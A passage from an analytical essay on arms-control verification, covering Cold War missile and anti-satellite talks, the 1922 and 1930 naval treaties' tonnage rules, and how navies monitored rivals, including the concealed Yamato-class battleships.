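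The Soviet Union refused the inspections. Some Americans were relieved, since officials in Washington had concluded that inspections of American plants were not in the national interest. Eight years later the two countries signed SALT I, which froze the number of missile launchers and involved no inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. By the time of SALT, the United States trusted its satellite photographs enough to stop asking for inspections. The photographs reliably showed silos and submarines but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles.

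Vaynman, who co-wrote both studies, and Volpe offer a different explanation, which is that the rockets had changed. The first Soviet satellite went up in 1957 on a modified intercontinental missile, and for years both countries fired missiles and space rockets from similar pads above ground. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and stood for days at well-known launch centres while crews prepared them. The missiles were in hardened silos at remote sites, ready to fire at short notice. These differences meant that American analysts no longer needed to visit a site to know which kind of rocket it held.

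Vaynman and Volpe rely on two secret American intelligence estimates of the Soviet space programme. In 1962 the analysts reported that the military and space programmes "have used the same boosters and launching facilities". In 1971 they wrote that more complicated missions had required the Soviets to develop separate boosters and launch facilities for space. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that this separation, rather than better satellites, solved the problem of telling the two programmes apart.

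The 1962 estimate is evidence against a simple version of the satellite explanation. The United States already had spy satellites, and its analysts believed they had identified the main facilities of the Soviet space programme. A 1963 estimate, later published by the State Department, lists 18 intercontinental missile complexes with about 220 launchers. So the Americans could already count many launchers before they proposed the freeze.

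The 1971 estimate is weaker evidence. It supports the claim that the two kinds of rocket had diverged, but analysts can describe only the differences they can see, so better intelligence could also explain why they reported these differences. Richelson (2015), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Soviet Space Program*, finds that the estimates reflected growing American capabilities as well as a growing Soviet programme. By 1969, for example, analysts understood Soviet eavesdropping satellites more clearly than before. Vaynman and Volpe also accept in their appendix that improving satellites made the differences between missile and space sites easier to observe.

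Space boosters had not become completely distinct from missiles, either. In a fact book on Soviet launchers, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) described one launcher as a modified intercontinental missile with an extra upper stage. It had carried the first cosmonauts as well as reconnaissance satellites, and it was still launching weather satellites after 1967. The last American space rocket descended from the Thor missile flew until 2018. Where the two sides kept their rockets and how they prepared them for launch probably distinguished missiles from space rockets more than the designs did.

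Better satellites and clearer differences between military and civilian goods both helped, but the switch from missiles to launchers seems more important than either explanation alone suggests. Negotiators chose an item that took advantage of both, since satellites could see silos, and silos had no civilian use in the 1970s. Once the limit applied to silos, it mattered much less whether a rocket in a warehouse was a booster or a missile, because it needed a launcher before it could threaten anyone.

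Neither explanation shows that a freeze on launchers would have succeeded in 1964. The Soviet Union then had fewer weapons than the United States, so a freeze would have kept it behind. By the early 1970s the two forces were roughly equal, and Moscow had less to lose from a freeze.

Military and civilian items can also become harder to tell apart again. Until 2020 a mobile launcher was a fairly reliable sign of a missile, but that year Iran used one to launch a satellite. Converting a space rocket into a long-range missile still takes considerable work, but a civilian space programme provides better cover for that work in Iran today than it did in the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

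Another limit of the test is that an item has to be easy to find as well as easy to recognise. Cold War missile silos were both, but mobile launchers were only easy to recognise. A truck carrying a ballistic missile was plainly military, so Vaynman and Volpe count mobile missiles as easy to distinguish. But the trucks were hard to track, which is why the INF Treaty needed inspectors.

### Three failures to limit anti-satellite weapons

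In the same years, space technology moved in the opposite direction. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without provisions for verification, and American officials were content to rely on their own intelligence. Most satellites then had one narrow job, which observers could infer from their behaviour. Spy satellites, for example, usually flew over the poles so that the turning Earth brought new territory under their cameras on each pass. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst showed that an informed outsider could usually identify the type of a Soviet satellite from public announcements. There was also little incentive to cheat, since a missile could deliver a nuclear weapon more cheaply than a satellite.

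During the 1970s both countries began to operate space stations, and the United States developed the Space Shuttle. These projects needed spacecraft that could change course, approach another object in orbit and dock with it. A spacecraft with these abilities could reach a satellite either to repair it or to wreck it. Meanwhile, satellites had become useful to conventional military forces and to business, so an inspector who examined one could learn about much more than the nuclear balance.

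The superpowers discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time.

President Carter's administration wanted a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons, but senior officials admitted privately that verification "would be extremely difficult" because so many other space systems could serve as weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Shuttle in the ban. The Americans replied that they would not use it to attack satellites, but they could not find a way for the Soviets to check this. The Americans also suspected that the Soviets might hide weapons on ordinary satellites.

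The Soviet Union made new proposals in the early 1980s, but George Shultz, the American secretary of state, rejected them over verification. President Reagan's administration told Congress in 1984 that a country practising docking could secretly develop spacecraft able to manoeuvre into another country's satellite or explode beside it. Inspections might in principle show whether a country was doing this, but the administration thought the information they revealed would create "an unacceptable risk". The last round ended in the same way, with American officials saying that a ban would need on-site inspection but unwilling to let Soviet inspectors examine American satellites.

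Vaynman and Volpe's best evidence comes from 1979, because it allows a comparison between two weapons under the same political conditions. In June the two governments signed SALT II, a further agreement on missiles, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan cannot explain this failure, because the talks had stalled well before it began that December. Similarly, in the late 1980s the superpowers accepted elaborate inspections for missiles but not for satellites.

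The Reagan administration's statements deserve more caution, because it had another reason to avoid a ban. The United States was developing an anti-satellite missile that a fighter aircraft could launch. Richelson describes a 1983 CIA study which concluded that the missile could attack most Soviet reconnaissance satellites and that the Soviets would have little defence against it. The administration may therefore have found verification problems a convenient argument against a ban. Carter's officials are more reliable sources, since they were seeking a ban and recorded their doubts in private.

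Some analysts could still tell satellites apart. A 1973 paper in the Nixon Library sorts Soviet launches by programme and concludes that most since the mid-1960s had served military or intelligence purposes. Richelson infers from another document that the United States could even tell when a particular Soviet satellite was taking photographs, and of what. American intelligence often knew what a satellite was doing, but it could not rule out other uses later.

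This suggests that the choice of item contributed to the failure. A ban on every system able to attack a satellite also covered many spacecraft that were not meant as weapons. Purpose-built anti-satellite weapons remained largely separate from civilian projects, so a limit on those alone would have been easier to check. But it would not have covered the Shuttle and its Soviet equivalents, which were what each side said it feared. The problem has since become worse. In 2018 a British-led experiment tested a net and a small harpoon for collecting debris in orbit, and either could in principle catch a working satellite.

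### Weapon, component, plant or input

If negotiators cannot find an item that is distinct from civilian goods at one stage of production, they can look at another. The finished weapon is usually the easiest to recognise, because by then it has its guns, armour or launcher. A limit on finished weapons also leaves civilian industry alone, but it applies late. A state can comply while it collects parts or prepares factories, and then build the weapons quickly.

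A component can be a good choice if every weapon needs it and civilians do not. The silo is the best example, if we count it as part of the missile system. Most components are worse choices than the weapons they go into, because civilians widely use engines, pumps and semiconductors. Others are distinctive but too secret to show to inspectors. In 1964 American officials considered a ban on re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. They found that inspections could verify the ban but might reveal to inspectors how American warheads worked and how they evaded defences.

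**A production plant** is hard to hide, and a limit on plants gives earlier warning than a limit on weapons. Such a limit works best when there are few plants and each does one thing. The Allies had neither advantage in Germany after the First World War, when they tried to stop some 7,000 factories from making arms. They told their inspectors to separate general machinery from machinery designed for war, such as lathes for boring guns, but many machines could do either kind of work. One firm, Rheinmetall, made artillery under the guise of railway development. The Allies left much of the machinery in place because Germany needed it to pay reparations, so inspectors had to keep returning without notice. A great power would refuse such visits, which Germany had to accept because it had lost the war.

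**An input**, such as fissile material, gives the earliest warning, but its purpose is the least clear because it is furthest from the weapon. American analysts wrote in 1963 that the early stages of making plutonium for a bomb were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". An official noted in 1967 that the United States could often locate a nuclear plant by itself but could not usually tell what went on inside. An input is therefore a good choice only if states will admit inspectors, as many have for nuclear material because it has few other uses. The same approach would be much harder for an input that much of industry buys.

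Together, these points and the timing test for verification suggest a rough rule. Negotiators should start with the finished weapon, where the military purpose is clearest, and move back along the production chain only as far as needed to give rivals time to respond. By this rule, a limit on battleships can apply to the ship itself, while a limit on nuclear weapons has to cover the fissile material. Bombers in the 1920s had no good stopping point, because the factory one step back from the finished aircraft looked like any other aircraft factory.

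## Defining the limit: tonnage and guns in the naval treaties

The negotiators at Washington in 1921 wanted to limit battleships and needed a rule that a foreign admiralty could check by counting. A navy could get around a limit on the number of ships by building bigger ones, or around a limit on size by building more. The treaty they signed on 6 February 1922 (printed in Foreign Relations of the United States under *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) therefore set a total tonnage for each navy, a maximum size for each ship and a timetable for building.

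### The rules of 1922

| | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Their tonnage | Ceiling for capital ships | Ceiling for aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The United States and Britain were each allowed 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy were each allowed 175,000 tons, a third of the American figure. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a bore wider than 16 inches. At the maximum size, these totals allowed fifteen battleships each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy.

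An aircraft carrier could weigh up to 27,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches. Almost every other warship had to stay within 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. In practice this limited cruisers, the fast and lightly armoured ships that scouted for the fleet and protected trade. The treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines.

Apart from carriers, any new warship counted as a capital ship if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. This left no class of warship between cruisers and capital ships, and a navy could not avoid the limit on total capital-ship tonnage by putting battleship guns on a small hull.

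The ceilings applied only to future replacements. The negotiators listed by name the existing ships each navy could keep, which is why Britain could start 55,000 tons above its ceiling. The historian Thomas Buckley notes in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (edited by Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) that the treaty would not have brought the American and British fleets level until 1942. Because the existing ships were listed by name, nobody needed to measure them. They kept the tonnage their own navies had given them, and national systems for calculating tonnage differed, so the 1922 totals in the table are not strictly comparable.

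Under the building holiday, no power could start a capital ship until November 1931, apart from two British ships and a few that France and Italy could begin from 1927. After that, a navy could replace a capital ship twenty years after its completion and lay the new keel as early as three years before then. It had to tell the other powers when it laid the keel, and give them the new ship's tonnage, length, beam and draught.

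Scrapping came in two stages. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, a navy had to remove a condemned ship's guns, ammunition, torpedoes, range-finders and radio, along with either its side armour or its engines, so that the ship could not quickly return to service. Within eighteen months, the navy had to sink the ship or break it up.

Other clauses dealt with less obvious ways to acquire a battleship. A power could not sell or give a warship to a foreign navy, build an oversized one for a foreign customer, or, if war broke out, seize a warship it was building for another country. It could strengthen the decks of merchant ships in peacetime, but only to take guns of up to 6 inches.

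### What the navies gave up

In July 1922, New Zealand's delegate reported to his government on the ships that the American, British and Japanese navies would give up. His report, held by the National Library of New Zealand, lists 30 American ships of 845,740 tons, 20 British ships of more than 400,000 tons and 18 Japanese ships, also of more than 400,000 tons. The total is over 1.6 million tons, more than the 1.38 million tons that the three navies kept.

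The delegate's American total includes fifteen unfinished ships, on which the United States had already spent 332 million dollars, but the treaty allowed it to complete two of them and convert two others into carriers. The delegate's figures add up to 68 ships, while Hoffman, an American Marine Corps officer who taught naval history, counted 66 in 1991. The difference probably comes from the count for Japan. A copy of the treaty's table for Japan on ibiblio, an online archive, lists 16 ships that Japan had built or begun and eight more that it had planned but not started.

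Much of this tonnage was old. In March 1923, five months before the treaty took effect, the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that the United States had sold or dismantled seven finished battleships, all obsolete, but had also stopped work on eleven new ones (Hansard, 1923). By then Britain had made 18 ships unfit for war.

### Weighing a ship without its fuel

To limit tonnage, the negotiators had to define how heavily loaded a ship would be when weighed, because a warship weighs thousands of tons more with a full load than with empty tanks. One option was to weigh every ship with the same fraction of its fuel, water, ammunition and provisions on board. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, explains that the Americans objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific. An American ship needed far more fuel than an Italian one built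 for the Mediterranean, so a cap that included fuel would have left it less weight for guns and armour.

The compromise was standard displacement. This is the weight of a ship that is complete, manned and ready for sea, with all its ammunition, food, drinking water and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers.

Standard displacement, the weight the treaties limited, excludes fuel and reserve boiler water. Suppose an American cruiser weighs 13,000 tons when it leaves port, including 2,800 tons of oil and 200 tons of reserve boiler water. Its standard displacement is 10,000 tons, exactly the treaty maximum. Now suppose an Italian cruiser needs only 1,500 tons of oil and boiler water. If the 10,000-ton cap had applied to the full load, the American designers would have had 7,000 tons for the ship itself and the Italians 8,500. Because the cap applied to standard displacement,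 both had 10,000.

So the definition favoured navies that needed long range, above all the American one, but it did not remove their disadvantage completely. Naval Gazing judges that the American ship would still have been the weaker of the two. One reason is that large tanks need a larger hull, and the hull's weight counts toward the limit.

No ship was ever in the condition the treaty describes, because nobody has a reason to load a warship with shells, food and a full crew while its tanks are empty. The ship's designers therefore had to calculate its official weight. Foreigners could compare that figure with the ship's length, beam and draught, but they could not weigh the ship, and Japan later exploited this to understate the weight of some cruisers.

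### The race in cruisers

The American plan of 1921 would have applied similar ratios to smaller warships. France refused, having accepted a small share of capital ships only on condition that its cruisers, destroyers and submarines remained unrestricted. Britain was privately relieved. It believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, and Buckley thinks it would probably have blocked the limit if France had not. The negotiators did not limit the numbers of these ships for political reasons, not because they thought cruisers were hard to detect.

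They did cap the size of each cruiser, taking the figure from Britain's large Hawkins class. This maximum soon became the normal size. A navy that built a smaller cruiser saved money but gained no extra tonnage for other ships, since there was no limit on total cruiser tonnage, and its ship would be at a disadvantage against a 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns.

Japan and Britain started large cruiser programmes soon after the conference. Hoffman reports that by 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction and the United States had 155,000. France also built cruisers and submarines to make up for its small share of capital ships. All of this was legal, and it is an example of substitution, in which a state keeps to the letter of a limit but competes in something it does not cover. Buckley describes how American politicians still resented it as unsporting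 and contrary to the spirit of the treaty.

President Coolidge tried to stop the competition at a conference in Geneva in 1927. His delegates wanted the 5:5:3 ratio for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The United States had so few modern cruisers, however, that it would have had to build more to reach its share. Britain wanted between 50 and 70 cruisers, large and small, and the Americans would not accept so many at a conference meant to reduce navies. The talks failed, and in 1929 Congress authorised fifteen heavy cruisers.

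### Battle cruisers become aircraft carriers

The treaty itself encouraged another substitution by letting each power build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons, instead of 27,000, and use the hulls of capital ships it would otherwise have to scrap. The United States turned two unfinished battle cruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) points out that the navies had used nearly all of their battleship allowances but almost none of their carrier allowances. A navy that wanted to build a large ship could therefore start only a carrier.

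Hoffman found that the US Navy asked Congress for carriers throughout the 1920s, but its senior board ranked them last among its requests and put modernising battleships first. He concludes that *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, the forerunners of the large carriers of the Second World War, existed only because of the treaty.

The definition of a carrier covered only ships of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count towards the total. Japan laid down a small carrier, *Ryūjō*, in 1929. The next year the powers changed the definition to include carriers of any size.

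### The London treaty of 1930

In April 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit the classes that the Washington treaty had left free. The text, which the naval reference site NavWeaps reproduces as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, sets these totals in tons for the end of 1936:

| Class | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan's share of the US figure |
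|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (guns of 6.1 inches or less) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All four | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Japan obtained 70 per cent across the four classes, the ratio it had failed to get for capital ships in 1922. The treaty also limited the United States to 18 heavy cruisers, Britain to 15 and Japan to 12. The powers extended the holiday on building capital ships to the end of 1936 and agreed to remove nine more from their fleets.

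Splitting cruisers by gun size allowed Britain to have many small ones and the United States to have more large ones. A further clause let the United States give up any of its last three heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each. The negotiators had set a rate of exchange, about one and a half tons of light cruiser for each ton of heavy cruiser, that would bring American cruiser tonnage to within two tons of Britain's 339,000 if the United States replaced all three. Subtracting three heavy cruisers of 10,000 tons each from the American total of 323,500 tons and adding three times 15,166 tons gives 338,998.

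This precision made the treaty much more complicated than the one of 1922. It had to define the line between light cruisers and destroyers (1,850 tons and 5.1-inch guns) and define standard displacement separately for submarines. No more than 16 per cent of a navy's destroyer tonnage could be in ships of over 1,500 tons, and no more than a quarter of its cruiser tonnage in ships with landing decks for aircraft. A navy could also move up to a tenth of its allowance between light cruisers and destroyers.

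Small ships caused particular trouble because many had peaceful or minor duties. The negotiators exempted all warships of up to 600 tons. Between 600 and 2,000 tons, a ship was exempt only if it had no torpedoes, no gun above 6.1 inches, no more than four guns above 3 inches and a designed speed of no more than twenty knots. The negotiators went back to naming individual ships for those that fitted no category, such as old minelayers and a yacht.

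The wording of one article was still unclear. A month after signing, the United States wrote to Japan, and soon afterwards to Britain, to confirm that "category" in that article also meant "sub-category". Otherwise a navy might have replaced worn-out light cruisers with heavy ones. Both governments agreed, although Britain attached a reservation about one of its own classes.

France and Italy stayed out of the new totals because they could not settle their own rivalry. Britain had to consider their fleets as well as the American and Japanese ones, so it insisted on a clause that let any of the three powers exceed its total if building by a country outside the agreement threatened its security. The other two could then increase theirs in proportion. The clause kept the agreement from depending on countries that had not joined it, but it also meant that any of the totals could rise.

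The added detail gave opponents more to attack. The US Senate debated the Washington treaty for a few days in 1922, and only one senator voted against it. In 1930 admirals and senators argued for weeks over types of cruiser. One of their objections was that a limit to 6-inch guns helped Britain, which could mount guns of that size on its huge merchant fleet. Buckley attributes much of the hostility to resentment of Britain, so a simpler treaty might have faced some of it too.

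The London treaty slowed the competition it addressed. It mostly held navies at their existing strength, as Hoffman says, but in 1930 and 1931 Japan's naval building fell to its lowest level since the First World War. Japan's government at the time favoured both the treaty and lower spending, so the treaty explains only part of the drop.

### Choices in writing a limit

A cap on the size of each unit usually needs a limit on the total as well. In the 1920s, capital ships had both limits but cruisers had only the cap, so each navy built as many cruisers of the maximum size as it could afford. With a total but no cap, a navy could have put its whole allowance into a few giant ships that its rivals felt obliged to match.

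Limits on quantity also push states to compete in quality. Navies that could not build new battleships improved their old ones. The negotiators had expected this and let each navy add up to 3,000 tons to an existing ship, but only to protect it against aircraft and submarines. This restriction was weaker than they thought, because thicker deck armour also protects a ship from shells that fall steeply at long range. The negotiators also forbade most changes to the main guns, but governments disagreed over whether a navy could alter its turrets so that the guns pointed higher and fired further. The United States at first thought it could not, but changed its mind after Britain took the view that it could. Britain later complained that American modernisation broke the treaty.

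A simple rule can survive some exceptions, but rivals will want something in return for each one. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had proposed that everyone stop building at once and scrap whatever was unfinished. Japan insisted on keeping *Mutsu*, a battleship that it said was already complete and that schoolchildren had helped to pay for. In return, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* needed another exception because they came out at about 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000. The United States brought them under it by claiming the 3,000-ton allowance for protecting existing ships.

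Tonnage is a reasonable single measure of a warship because almost everything that makes a ship powerful adds weight, but it leaves a lot out. *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*, on the website StrategyPage, compared the total weight of shells that each fleet could fire if every heavy gun fired once. The British total was about 5 per cent higher than the American one. The Americans had more guns, but many of them were smaller.

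Tonnage also doesn't reflect how far a fleet must sail to fight. The American fleet would have had to cross an ocean to fight Japan, and Japan accepted 60 per cent of the American tonnage only after Britain and the United States agreed to build no new bases or fortifications across most of the western Pacific. John Maurer, in Goldstein and Maurer, concludes that this left Japan dominant in those waters despite its smaller fleet. Adding measures, as the powers did in 1930, makes a comparison fairer but gives the parties more definitions to dispute. I think the Washington negotiators did better by keeping a crude measure and bargaining separately over what it missed than they would have with a finer index.

 

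Unlike a cap, a ban on new construction leaves shipyards without orders, so they lose their skilled workers and may close. The holiday did lasting damage to the private British firms that built battleships. In terms of the timing test, idle yards lengthen both the time a cheat needs to build a ship and the time its rivals need to respond. David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, had argued unsuccessfully for slow, continuous building for this reason.

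### Whether the treaties only redirected the race

Bruce Berkowitz argued in his 1987 book *Calculated Risks* that the Washington treaty may have been irrelevant because domestic politics would have stopped the battleships anyway. He also compared arms limits to price controls, which hold down prices without removing the causes of inflation. The race in cruisers and the conversion of battle cruisers into carriers support that comparison.

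But the new competition was much smaller than the one it replaced. All the modern cruisers that Japan and the United States had built or begun by 1927 totalled 369,000 tons, less than half of what the United States alone gave up in capital ships. Maurer cites a British projection that by 1928, without a treaty, Britain would have had 13 capital ships designed since the battle of Jutland in 1916, Japan would have completed its programme of 16, and the United States would have had 24 modern ones. Under the treaty the three navies together had eight ships of the newest generation, and Japan completed no battleships during the holiday.

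The projection is best read as an upper limit, because it came from an admiralty that wanted money for ships. Congress had slowed the American programme before the conference and might never have paid to finish it. Hoffman, who defends the treaties, says the American and British navies would have been no bigger without them. Andrade (1966), in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, likewise found that neglect by Congress hurt the US Navy more than treaty limits did.

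Maurer replies to Berkowitz that the participants expected something quite different. By early 1921 the British government had reluctantly decided to build against the United States and Japan if it could not get an agreement. Even with an agreement, the US Navy's senior board wanted to complete its whole programme, and Britain was ready to build at least eight new ships in response. A treaty that let everyone finish the ships they had started was therefore quite possible, and would have led to much larger fleets. Governments also tend to scrap old weapons and protect new ones, but in 1922 they kept many old battleships and gave up most of the new ones.

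The treaty's savings are harder to establish. American naval spending stayed at about 350 million dollars a year through the 1920s. According to Buckley, the historian William Braisted suggests that the money for battleships went into the two big carriers and naval aviation instead. The treaty only postponed some of the cost, since the navy had to replace its ageing battleships in the late 1930s. It seems to have done more to prevent an increase in spending than to cut it.

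Demand for battleships had persisted. From 1934, as the end of the limits approached, the US Navy consistently asked for more battleships than carriers. That year's programme had seven battleships and one carrier.

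## Watching production from outside

The naval treaties provided for no inspectors, so each navy had to check the others' figures for their new ships itself and find any unannounced ships.

### What gave a battleship away

Battleships were hard to build in secret, partly because work on the hull was slow and done in the open. Only a few slipways and building docks in any country could hold one, and only a few steelworks could make its armour plate or forge its gun barrels. Governments usually had to ask a parliament for the money, and newspapers followed both the votes and the ships.

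Naval attachés, officers posted to embassies abroad, put these signs together. Pyke (2016), in *Blinded by the Rising Sun*, studied the files of the American attachés in Tokyo and found that the attachés were their government's most important source on the Japanese forces. In the 1920s the job was easy. When the naval attaché wrote to the Navy Ministry to ask about Japan's naval aircraft, it answered in full. A Japanese officer even suggested that the two navies exchange photographs of all their ships.

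Japan restricted access more tightly as it left the treaty system. At the Sasebo navy yard in 1936, American visitors got into some of the workshops only after protesting to the commander. In 1937 the Japanese kept American visitors away from the building ways and the dry dock, though the visitors saw more than they had expected during a boat ride across the yard. The only photographs of the base in American naval intelligence files were three views of the harbour from 1908.

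In the 1920s, watching from outside depended partly on Japanese courtesy, which Japan could withdraw without breaking any rule. Coe and Vaynman are right that rivals could detect a battleship without inspectors, but those rivals also had a lot of informal help at the time.

### Counting ships and weighing them

The British Admiralty had good reason to trust its count of foreign ships and guns more than its estimates of their weight. To count ships, an observer only has to see the hulls. A larger gun normally leaves signs too, such as new lathes, test firings and wider turrets.

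Weight is harder to check because nobody can see it directly. If a battleship 730 feet long and 108 feet wide is 5 per cent over a 35,000-ton limit, the extra 1,750 tons push the hull only a little more than a foot deeper into the water. The ship may also carry several thousand tons of fuel, which the treaty measure leaves out, so an observer who sees it floating a foot low cannot tell whether its designers cheated or its tanks are full.

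American records support the Admiralty's view. When Japan modernised its old battleships between the wars, the Americans followed most of the changes, such as new boilers and thicker armour. But Pyke found that they underestimated the resulting displacement by several thousand tons. They also failed to notice that the ships of the Kongō class could now reach 30 knots instead of 26.

Much larger excesses are obvious. In the 1930s Germany enlarged two armoured ships from 10,000 tons to 26,000. According to a transcript on the Battleship Bismarck Website, Erich Raeder, the former head of the German navy, agreed at the Nuremberg trial that any foreign admiralty's expert would notice the difference on sight. He was surely right about an increase of that size, though it suited his defence to say that the ships were no secret.

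### What codebreaking added

Intercepted signals could supply measurements that attachés could not get by eye. In 1936 American listeners picked up signals from the speed trials of *Nagato*, a newly modernised Japanese battleship. The ship reached 25 knots, while the US Navy had assumed 23.5. The navy's senior board responded by raising the required speed of its next battleships to 27 knots.

Codebreakers contributed more to the negotiations than to checking compliance. At Washington in 1921–22 the Americans read the telegrams that told Japan's delegates the lowest ratio they could accept, and used them to hold Japan to it. Webster's *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930* cites the historian John Ferris's judgment that Japan might have ended up with 60 per cent of the American tonnage anyway. The American position was strong, and the *New York Times* had guessed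 how far Japan would give way.

When the British hosted the London conference of 1930, the delegations' telegrams passed through their cable offices, and British codebreakers read 397 messages. They read nearly all the Japanese telegrams but had only partial success with American codes, and the French and Italians sent many of their important messages by diplomatic bag. The codebreakers were not always quick enough. They took five days to read a telegram in which Japan's delegates advised Tokyo to accept the compromise on offer, and five weeks to read an earlier one showing that the Japanese naval authorities would rather let the talks fail than give way.

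Ferris thinks the intercepts influenced how Britain bargained but not what it wanted. They helped the British negotiator Robert Craigie find terms on cruisers that both Japan and the United States could present as a success. The spying also did political damage. In 1931 Herbert Yardley, who had led the American codebreakers, published a book about their work, including what they had done at the Washington conference. Ferris argues that the disclosure discredited the Washington treaty in Japan, along with the politicians who favoured naval limits. This effect is hard to separate from the other reasons for Japanese hostility to the treaties, but the book certainly gave the treaties' opponents a good argument.

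### The Yamato class

Japan's largest battleships severely tested all these methods, although they broke no treaty. Japan began planning the Yamato class in 1935, after giving notice that it would leave the treaty system, and laid down the first ship in 1937, when the limits no longer bound it. *Yamato* and its sister *Musashi* each displaced 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old maximum, and carried nine 18.1-inch guns, the largest ever mounted on a warship.

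The Japanese navy tried to hide the battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi* while it built them. It knew that foreigners studied its budget, so it disguised part of the cost as spending on destroyers that did not exist. It officially listed the guns' calibre as 40 centimetres, when it was 46. At Kure it put fences around *Yamato* and covered the harbour-side windows of passing trains. *Musashi*, at Nagasaki, was easier to see, so the navy hung large curtains around the yard and built a warehouse to block the view from the American consulate.

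Foreign navies still found out that Japan was building something very big. In December 1936 the American ambassador, Grew, told Washington that the attachés in Tokyo thought a 50,000-ton battleship possible (*The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, 1936). His British colleague had told him privately that Japan was testing 18-inch guns. In January 1938 the American attaché, Harold Bemis, was inclined to think that the ships did not greatly exceed 35,000 tons. But after collecting the other attachés' views, he reported two battleships considerably larger than that, with perhaps two more to follow, and Japan did eventually begin four.

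A year later a British officer visited Nagasaki and used the welding lights behind the screens to estimate that the hull was more than 720 feet long. *Musashi* was 839 feet long. An error in length produces a much larger error in weight, because a longer ship is usually also wider and deeper. A 720-foot ship with *Musashi*'s proportions would weigh only about 40,000 tons.

Pyke and a chronology on NavWeaps give these American estimates and reports from Tokyo:

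| Date | Who made the estimate | Displacement (tons) | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | US attaché in Tokyo | 45,000–55,000, for designs | No figure |
| January 1938 | US attaché in Tokyo | Considerably over 35,000 | 16-inch |
| October 1939 | US attaché in Tokyo | 40,000–43,000 | Twelve 16-inch |
| October 1942 | Office of Naval Intelligence, Washington | 35,000 | Nine 16-inch |
| February 1944 | Photo interpreters and ship designers | At least 60,000 | 18-inch |
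| December 1944 | Office of Naval Intelligence, Washington | 45,000 | Nine 16-inch |
| True figures | | 64,000 | Nine 18.1-inch |

The estimates did not improve steadily. The attaché's 1936 figure was more accurate than the one Washington used in 1942. In February 1944 an aircraft photographed one of the ships at the Pacific base of Truk, and interpreters correctly concluded that it had 18-inch guns. Ship designers calculated that such a ship must weigh at least 60,000 tons, then argued that it would be impractical. In June a Japanese prisoner revealed that the guns' name was false by repeating sailors' jokes about it. Naval intelligence in Washington still listed the smaller guns that December.

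Pyke attributes part of the error to mirror imaging, in which analysts assume that a rival will build what their own side would. The US Navy was arming its new battleships with 16-inch guns, so it expected Japan to do the same. Evidence about factories could also mislead. The Soviet attaché found where Japan was developing its guns but wrongly concluded that Japan could not make such large barrels without importing lathes.

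Counts of ships could also be wrong. The American report of October 1939 listed eight capital ships under construction in Japan, when Japan had laid down only two of the Yamato class. Even so, foreign navies knew that the ships existed several years before they knew the ships' size.

### Whether the error mattered

The historian Malcolm Muir argues that, because it lacked good figures, the US Navy designed its battleships against irrelevant standards, such as expiring treaty limits and British ships it would never fight. Pyke accepts this with reservations. Rumours of very large Japanese ships had been enough for the United States, Britain and France to invoke a clause in the 1936 treaty that allowed battleships of up to 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns. American designers also cared more about making the new ships fast enough to protect aircraft carriers than about matching the largest Japanese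 battleship. Aircraft eventually sank Japan's two largest battleships, *Yamato* and *Musashi*.

The Americans were lucky that battleships no longer decided naval wars. Otherwise, they would have learned very late that they faced guns with a range of 45,000 yards, about 3,000 more than their own 16-inch guns.

The estimates were nearly good enough for checking a treaty, though. If a 35,000-ton limit had still applied to Japan, Bemis's report would have been grounds for a challenge almost four years before *Yamato* entered service. A rival needs much less information to notice that a ship is far over a limit than to build its equal. Proving the violation in public would have been harder. In 1939 the Japanese navy refused to tell the *New York Times* whether it was building "super-battleships". On another occasion a spokesman denied that Japan was building any ship "of 40,000 or 45,000 tons",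 which was literally true because the new battleships were larger than that.

### What satellites could count

From 1960 the United States could photograph places that its attachés would never visit. Its first successful reconnaissance satellites, in a programme called CORONA, could distinguish objects about eight metres across, according to *Breakout Warning* (Perry 1977), a secret study for the US arms control agency. By 1970 the best American satellites could distinguish objects of about 45 centimetres. CORONA searched large areas, and a second type, GAMBIT, took close-up pictures of important places. Both sent their film back to earth in capsules.

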